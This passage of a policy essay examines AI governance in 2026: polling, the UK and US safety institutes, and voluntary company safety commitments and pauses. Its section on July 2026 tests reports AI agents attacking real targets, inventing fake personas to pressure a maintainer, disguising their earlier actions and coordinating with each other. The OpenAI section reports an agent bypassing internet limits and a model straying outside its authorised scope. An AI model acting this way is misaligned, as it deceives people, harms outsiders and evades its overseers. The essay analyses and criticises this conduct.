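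### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Recent polls, all American, find public concern about AI, which indicates that AI risk has not dropped out of public debate. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted for the Associated Press in late September. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,002 registered voters. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* covers a poll in which the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about the government's record. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) carries less weight because the group also advises on political messages,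 but its figures are close to the others.

| Poll | Question, in substance | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Brighter Side of News | Has government done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little | 65% | 77% | 53% |
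| Navigator Research | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | More | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Fox News | Should regulation put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first? | Public interest | 80% | 83% | 77% |

Wording explains some of the differences. Few people will say they oppose "the public interest", which probably accounts for the high figure in the last row. The first three questions don't mention a drawback to restrictions, and nearly two-thirds chose the more restrictive answer each time. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey that did mention one. Most people wanted AI to develop more slowly, and very few wanted to stop it, but most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

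The parties agree most on the goals that are hardest to oppose. In the NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. Swyngedouw's point about climate change applies to the first goal, since nearly everyone can support human control without agreeing on anything else. But the same people disagree about goals when pollsters ask about them, and more than three years after the extinction statement, concern about control has not displaced concern for workers.

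Polls show low trust in AI companies, government and both political parties. CBS News found that people tend not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves. Its *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May, two-thirds of respondents thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use, although Republicans were divided. Large majorities also thought that companies were promoting AI to gain power and replace workers, so the public is still aware of corporate power. In the NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

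### Whether people think they can influence it

People can argue about a subject constantly and still think that nothing they do will affect it. American election researchers have long measured this belief by asking whether people agree that "people like me" have no say in what the government does. No major poll of 2026 seems to have asked that question about AI.

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who responded to the NORC poll and expects self-driving trucks to take his job. He said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", and added that AI was "going to evolve". This is discursive depoliticization by someone with nothing to gain from it, but one man's remark can't show how common the feeling is. Distrust of both parties can lead people to organise as well as to give up, so it isn't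 the same as resignation either.

Navigator Research found that Americans trust independent experts, outside both government and the AI industry, more than anyone else to regulate AI. If that is right, a government that hands AI regulation to an expert body is not necessarily acting against voters' wishes. But the finding is about experts in general, and that trust may not extend to an actual body, which depends on a budget, a minister who sets its remit, and companies that decide how much it may see.

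## AI safety institutes as arm's-length bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, often before companies release them. Critics suspect that such institutes turn political questions about AI into technical ones. The British institute is only loosely an "arm's-length body", because it is part of a ministry and has no statutory basis. Its American counterpart is in much the same position.

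### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to study the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It had £100 million, according to Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. That November, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described recent advances in AI as "impactful, rapid, and unpredictable".

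The institute became a research organisation inside that department. Parliament passed no law to set it up, so it can't demand a model from a company, forbid a release or fine anyone. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 MPs on the science committee were worried that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, although they had agreed to at Bletchley.

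Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it more independence. The bill did not appear. When an MP asked about regulatory powers for the institute in March 2025, the junior minister Feryal Clark still spoke of an ambition to legislate (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Asked about statutory powers in July, she said only that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI "at the point of use", meaning where a bank or hospital uses a system rather than where a company trains it (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

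By the time of those answers, the institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute, a change the technology secretary announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

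By late 2026 the institute had more money but still no powers. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for it in the October Budget. The AI minister's September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), covered new funding and guidance but announced no bill on the most advanced models. A Commons committee then called for a bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could delay or prohibit a model's release. A joint committee of MPs and peers has also called for a law and an independent regulator, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

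### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. Like the British institute, it could not compel companies to let it test their models, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do so in August 2024.

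In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kraus reports that its tasks now included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is closer to trade negotiation than to laboratory work. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in keeping with the president's order that federal agencies use the phrase "Super Intelligence". WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

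### Who decides, and who answers

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can both make decisions that bind others. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

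| Body | What it decides | Who appoints | Who can overrule | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | How to test models that companies lend it | The government department | Ministers, who can change its task, budget or name | The minister, to Parliament; its directors can also appear before committees |
| US CAISI | How to test models, and what voluntary standards to propose | The Commerce Department | The commerce secretary and the president | The commerce secretary, to Congress |
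| Monetary Policy Committee | The official interest rate | Ministers, for eight of the nine members (seven in 1997) | The Treasury, in an emergency and with Parliament's approval after 28 days | The Governor, who must write an open letter to the Chancellor when inflation misses the target by more than a point |
| European Commission | Whether a company has broken the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the penalty | National governments nominate commissioners; the European Parliament approves them as a group | EU courts, which can cancel or change a fine | The commissioners, whom the European Parliament can dismiss as a group |

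The two testing institutes make no rulings for politicians to overturn, but politicians can change the institutes' work, and in both countries they did so in 2025 without a vote. British ministers therefore have more direct control over their institute than over the Monetary Policy Committee. They also have less reason to distance themselves from the institute, because it makes no unpopular decisions for them to disown.

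The Commission is the clearest case of delegation in AI policy, and some lawyers think the delegation goes too far. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to public health, public security and "society as a whole", among other things, but leaves these terms largely undefined. Palumbo's *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (2025) argues that companies and the Commission must then decide what these values mean and when they justify limiting somebody's rights. On his reading of EU case law, going back to a 1958 judgment, only the legislature may make such choices, for instance about coastguards' powers to detain people at sea. The AI Act's "society as a whole" is no more precise than his main example, "civic discourse", an undefined term in the EU's law on online platforms.

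Before the Act, companies chose which models to sell in Europe, so the Act took that decision from companies, not from politicians. But the legislators who wrote it left the enforcing body to set much of the limit on acceptable risk, which they could have set themselves. Gordon Brown, by contrast, kept the inflation target for the government and delegated only the interest rate. The British MPs' proposal of November 2026 is closer to Brown's arrangement. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the institute would supply evidence, and the new regulator would enforce the result.

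### Did the institutes take AI out of politics?

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Chen (2023), of the research group Data & Society, made an early version of the charge. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* warned of a "techno-bureaucracy" that would audit and evaluate AI systems without questioning the surveillance and the weakening of workers that make them profitable. Chen borrows a parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s, President Truman's administration promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, that phrase helped to legitimise police and prison violence that followed procedure, and reformers ended up arguing about how to modernise the police.

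Chen was describing a risk to the agenda. The stronger claim that politicians handed a decision to the institutes is wrong, because companies, not ministers, had been testing the models and choosing when to release them. According to Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the British institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. Some testing had therefore moved up Hay's map, from the private sphere into a government department.

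The move to arm's length is incomplete, because companies still decide on release and can withhold a model from the testers. Foreign governments can also obstruct access. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with the British institute until American testers had examined them. The request worked for a time. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* credits Narayan's lobbying with reversing what it calls a White House ban. A British minister thus had to negotiate with a foreign government for access that British law could have required of any company selling its models in Britain.

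A subtler version of the charge is that a testing body lets ministers look active without passing a law. Some evidence supports this, since Labour announced binding rules in 2024 and had not introduced them more than two years later. When an MP asked in October 2025 about making pre-release testing compulsory, Narayan's answer began with the institute's voluntary testing. When another MP asked in April 2026 about compulsory independent assessments, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that existing regulators should handle the vast majority of AI systems and that the institute's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions.

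These answers show that ministers used the institute as a reason to wait, but not that they would have legislated without it. Cabinet papers that compared a bill with the institute would be better evidence. Kraus describes a retreat from AI regulation across many democracies in 2025 and attributes it to the Trump administration, competition between countries, industry lobbying and growing evidence of AI's benefits. The European Commission, for example, withdrew a proposed law on AI liability. The institute's weakness has also become an argument for a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the institute "is not a regulator" and lists the lack of any legal power to obtain models as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards.

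### Which harms count

A body without powers can still influence which dangers a government worries about. If an institute has a team and a test for a danger, ministers receive regular findings about it, while other dangers depend on campaigners and journalists for attention. In 2023 the British institute's planned work included bias and misinformation, but when it changed its name, it announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle told the Commons that free speech and judgments about bias were not central to the team's work, and that his department dealt with them elsewhere, partly through a "fairness innovation challenge" that supports work on reducing bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

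Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, found in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the institute had also changed its public descriptions of itself. It had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability". Rachovitsa argues that risks remain speculative unless somebody researches them, so a government that stops looking can later say that there is no proof. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a campaigning research group, criticised the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI that carry dangers of their own.

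Rachovitsa overstates the change when she writes that both institutes now deal only with security, which she defines as protecting AI systems from outside attackers. In an answer of October 2025, a minister still listed risks from autonomous systems among the British institute's subjects (Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*), and such systems can do harm without an attacker.

An elected minister, not the technicians, narrowed the remit, and he defended the change in the Commons, where MPs could question him. His reason is also respectable from a democratic point of view, because people disagree about what counts as bias and a laboratory is a poor place to settle the matter. Britain already has law on bias, and the October 2025 answer mentions equality and data protection legislation. The odd result is that discrimination is covered by enforceable law but studied by few public scientists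 with access to unreleased models, while the most extreme dangers are studied by such scientists but covered by almost no law. An equality regulator that wanted to know how a new model treats job applicants would probably have to wait until after the model had been used to reject an applicant.

The American changes were more openly partisan. According to Rachovitsa, NIST told scientists who worked with its centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The British and American governments also proposed renaming the international network of institutes, but the other members refused. The director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". In 2025 politicians in both countries told the scientists which harms to study, so the institutes did not work like technical bodies that keep elected politicians out.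 A later government could reverse the instruction just as easily.

### The tests of July 2026

The British institute does make one kind of decision that affects outsiders, which is how to run its tests. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that its staff ran 122 times in July with seven models. The AI agents had to break into a simulated computer network. Staff left them connected to the internet so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

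In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It invented several people online to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. After somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and some of those agents found and used accounts it had left behind. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour and have found no evidence of harm to anyone outside the institute.

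The institute accepted part of the blame. Its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. No one was monitoring the agents live, and no one had told them to leave strangers alone. Some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, which may have pushed agents towards other methods. But in some runs, agents behaved this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

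The institute (AISI) briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, on the same day and published a 35-page technical report about a week later, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It also told GitHub and the users whom the agents had contacted. Narayan first presented the episode as a success, telling The Indian Express, "The actions failed. AISI caught it and stopped it quickly". Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic, whose model had done most of the damage, thanked the institute for its "leadership on this incident".

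On 4 September the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, but the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) contains no question about the institute's own tests. Three days later Narayan made a written statement, which does not let MPs question the minister on the spot. He discussed the institute's incident alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that comprehensive monitoring and the precautions the NCSC already recommended "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". This was harsher than his comment in August, and it implied, though he didn't say so, that the government's testers had not taken precautions that its own cyber experts advise. The institute says its set-up was common practice among people who test frontier models, but if both statements are true, the common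 practice was bad.

On the same day another committee, the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The request probably predated the tests, so the delay is not evidence that he was avoiding questions about them. Officials from the institute appeared before the MPs on 13 October, in the same session as whistleblowers and the AI companies. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

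The consequences were almost all internal. The institute promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable, and an audit of earlier tests. It also said it would work on an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but was still discussing the scope. There is no sign that anyone faced a penalty, and the October Budget increased the institute's funding.

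Unlike Michael Howard after the Parkhurst escapes, Narayan defended the institute and did not shift blame for its operations onto others. The institute did not hide its mistakes either. The weakness was that it chose its own reviewer and remedies, and MPs could only ask questions. The regulator that the MPs want would have power to pause high-risk testing. They were thinking mainly of companies, but the July tests are a good reason to apply the same power to the government's laboratory.

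### The case for experts without powers

Defenders of the institutes can argue that, without public testers, anyone debating AI risk in Parliament would have to rely largely on the companies for information. The Commons committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Rachovitsa, who regrets the British institute's change of direction, still credits it with the world's largest team working on the science of testing AI models. Political argument may depend on the knowledge this testing produces, much as arguments about jobs depend on official unemployment figures.

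Their second argument is continuity. The British institute began under a Conservative government and has survived a change of party and a further change of prime minister. De Zoete advised Sunak on AI before he worked for Labour ministers. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* explains that such a body can last because governments with different priorities can use its scientists. A government that cares mostly about growth can use them to spot new technology, and one that worries about national security can use them to understand threats from abroad. But survival does not guarantee a stable purpose. The American centre survived a change of president, but its purpose changed considerably.

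The third argument is that companies trust a body that cannot punish them. They let the British institute switch off safety filters and examine unreleased models, and they might show a regulator only what the law required. This is plausible, although nobody has been able to compare the two arrangements in Britain. Despite relying on that trust, the institute published which company's model had created the fake identities. The Commons committee counters that goodwill doesn't guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and the institute disagree about a model's safety. Legal powers to obtain models would secure access, and a separate regulator could hold them, leaving the institute to do the science.

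The institute has also brought AI risk to ministers, whereas NICE relieved them of having to refuse expensive drugs. At the end of November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (not Peter Burnham, the theorist of depoliticization), to warn him about AI systems that build their successors. In the letter, which they published (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), they said there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Andy Burnham read part of the letter to a committee of MPs and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

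According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister asked the institute to publish the letter. That was open of him, but a body inside a department is in a weak position to publish advice that a prime minister would rather keep private. He also gave the institute the new task of publishing details of international safety standards for the G20 countries to discuss. Anyone who drafts a safety standard has to assume some level of acceptable risk, and the Commons committee had asked ministers twelve days earlier to decide that level themselves.

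## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

When the Commons committee asked ministers to decide how much AI risk society should accept, companies had been making that decision themselves for more than three years. Many of their decisions take the form of voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law requires them to keep. Some critics say that governments used these commitments to hand a public decision to private firms. A more favourable reading is that in 2023 there was no public decision to hand over, and that the commitments let the public see what companies were deciding privately.

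### Four sets of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned and that a thief could use to run it. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time.

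At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks stating the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies chose the thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

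Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023 that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. If the company's tests find this ability in a model, the framework requires stronger safeguards before release or, at higher thresholds, before further training. The same company sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and can amend the framework.

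The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It fits on one page. In the text that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces, each company agrees to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into systems
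- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they reveal

The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't say what makes an auditor independent. An audit firm could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow inspection of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does have the gap she describes.

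In its first nine weeks, the accord mainly produced a timetable. On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They promised to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that they "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the January date.

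| Promise | Who wrote the text | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The White House, after talks with the companies | Nobody; the White House set up no monitoring | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The British and South Korean governments, with the companies | The companies report on themselves | Bad publicity |
| Company frameworks, from 2023 | Each company | The company, sometimes with testers it invites | The company may explain itself or change the framework; since January 2026, California can fine large developers that break their own |
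| White House accord, 2026 | The White House released it in the companies' name | An auditor that each company hires, and its own board | The text names no penalty; Trump called it "morally binding" |

How a voluntary commitment handles breaches matters most when a company and its critics disagree about whether the company kept its word. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took some weeks to publish the model's safety document. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promise it made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and the dispute went unresolved because nobody had the job of deciding who was right.

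### Scoring conduct against the promises

Wang and colleagues broke the eight 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "Report capabilities" and "Insider threat detection program", and looked for public evidence on each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 decisions, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

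Wang and colleagues found an average score of about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%, while Apple scored 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments, had the six highest scores.

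Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with eleven of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right. Three indicators for 16 companies make 48 possible points, and three companies scored two points each. If the other two companies that scored above zero got one point each, the total is 8 out of 48, or 16.7%. The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-made sound and images, is misleading because companies that made no such models got full marks.

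In Wang and colleagues' study, a score of zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect their model weights. Companies may also have earned points for things they would have done anyway. For example, every signatory reported its models' capabilities, which companies also do to advertise them. Wang and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the commitments changed what companies did, and they recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment.

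Two of the lowest scores are directly relevant to whether the commitments opened AI to democratic debate. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, through their agreements with the American AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand what AI is and what it can do.

A newer study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These results don't conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who measured how well companies kept their promises, not how good the promises were. A company can easily keep a promise that requires little, so a high compliance score doesn't show that the risk is low.

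### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities exceeded its safeguards. In October 2024 it added an exception that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its share of the extra risk would be small. If it used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

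Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and went much further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced the pledge with public risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. It also began to list what it would do alone separately from what it thought the whole industry should do.

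Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, it loses its place at the frontier, its access to the best models for safety research, and its influence on policy. The least careful companies would then set the pace, making everyone less safe. The company added that in 2023 it had hoped governments would follow with rules, but that politics in Washington had instead turned towards competitiveness.

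People who worked for or followed Anthropic would have recognised the reasoning. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* summarises the company's founding thesis as the belief that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded laboratories are at the frontier. In January 2026, a month before the change, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

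Whether this is a claim of necessity depends on whose choices it covers. A politician who says "there is no choice" usually denies that anyone has one. Amodei treated the arrival of powerful AI as inevitable, but he warned of disaster unless people intervened, so he thought people could still change the outcome. Similarly, in the February policy, Anthropic said it could not usefully stop by itself, but that action by the whole industry or by government could work.

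The claim about Anthropic alone is still weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that rivals' behaviour doesn't depend on what Anthropic promises. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months after Anthropic's first one, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. The British government had also been asking companies for such policies before the Bletchley summit, so Anthropic can't take all the credit, but the timing makes it unlikely that rivals ignore each other's promises. Another difficulty is who judges which rival is reckless. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 likewise allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If several companies each reserve the right to match the laxest of them, all their promises can weaken without any company intending it.

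On 30 November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily postponed pretraining for its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted better safeguards first. Smaller experiments continued, and he said the company would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with progress by January. He also said that six weeks mattered a great deal in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој*, which relayed his remarks from Bloomberg in Macedonian.

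Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic slowed down, apparently without asking any rival to do the same. Competition had made a delay harder but not impossible. A defender of the February policy could answer that circumstances had changed. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, and OpenAI had recently delayed its own work, so a pause put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it would have in February. That is a reasonable answer, and it confirms that events and policies could reduce the disadvantage of pausing.

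The old pledge and the new delay differ mainly in what an outsider can demand. Under the old policy, anyone could point to a test result and ask why training had not stopped. In November, the company itself decided when to pause, for how long, and on what conditions to resume. The February change needed neither a public vote nor a regulator's approval, though California's new law on frontier AI required large developers to publish any important change to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days.

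UA.News reports that Amodei wants federal law to require audits and to let a regulator ban a model that proves too dangerous, rather than leave such decisions to companies. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that this slowness undermines his plan to begin with transparency laws and add binding rules later. If powerful AI is one or two years away, as he has estimated, the plan leaves too little time, since California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass even a light law.

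### OpenAI stops and starts

OpenAI paused its own work four times in the ten weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

| When | What OpenAI held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet tighter controls | It could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of training aimed at deployment; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | A review of safety after the Hugging Face attack |
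| By 25 September | All other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with access to tools | An agent in training got round limits on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot |
| Reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) explains the September pause. The Associated Press connected that pause with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. Reuters reported the last decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September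 2026).

The pauses were real sacrifices for OpenAI, which earns its money from new models, and it made them faster than most legislatures could have acted. They are also the best evidence that a company can take its own framework seriously when doing so hurts its business. But the same people decided when to pause and when it was safe to continue. Between the second pause and the third, OpenAI classified Astra as "Critical" and began to release it two days later, with limits on its hacking abilities.

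Outsiders contributed information, but none of them could order OpenAI to stop or keep it from restarting. METR and another research group, Redwood, published reports on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. The British institute tested an early version of Astra with its filters off. A US senator opened an inquiry into the attack. Since June, an order described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) has also let American officials examine frontier models before release, but only if the company agrees. OpenAI said that it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left that judgment to the company itself.

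Aviation is different in this respect. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, regulators in one country after another grounded the model in March 2019. Boeing could not lift the order, and US airlines could not fly the aircraft again until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved its changes in November 2020. The FAA had been among the last regulators to act, and it had left much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own staff. Still, the relatives of the dead knew which officials to press and what those officials could do, whereas people worried about Astra had to appeal to OpenAI itself.

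OpenAI's leaders have asked for outside limits. The company called for mandatory national rules in September. Hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI's abilities should exceed those of humans. Someone would have to set those limits and check compliance, decisions that the pauses left to the company.

### Did the state give something away?

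Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) give the strongest version of the transfer reading in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the setting of risk thresholds and so subverted democratic processes. They use nuclear power as their standard for comparison. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that a nuclear plant's risk should not exceed the risks people routinely accept, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought experts in a democracy should calculate risks and the public's representatives should decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies now both calculate the risks and decide which are acceptable.

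This description of company frameworks is accurate, but it doesn't show that decisions moved from the state to companies, because companies were already making them, as with the testing institutes. On Hay's map, the decisions were in the private sphere before the White House commitments and stayed there afterwards. The argument is much stronger for military uses, the paper's main concern. Armed forces already have standards for how much risk a system may carry. If officials accept an AI company's looser tests in place of those standards, a decision has moved from the state to a firm.

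An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, examines governance frameworks, including the 2023 commitments, and objects that most of them leave developers to identify and reduce risks without much outside involvement. This objection doesn't depend on the baseline. The essay draws on Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's research on private labour and environmental standards, which found that firms lack independence and represent few interests beyond their own, so the public may distrust their standards even when the firms are sincere. Other scholars cited in the essay reply that only companies can realistically do the work, because they have most of the knowledge and money. Both sides could be right if companies did the testing and a public body decided what result was good enough, as the British MPs propose.

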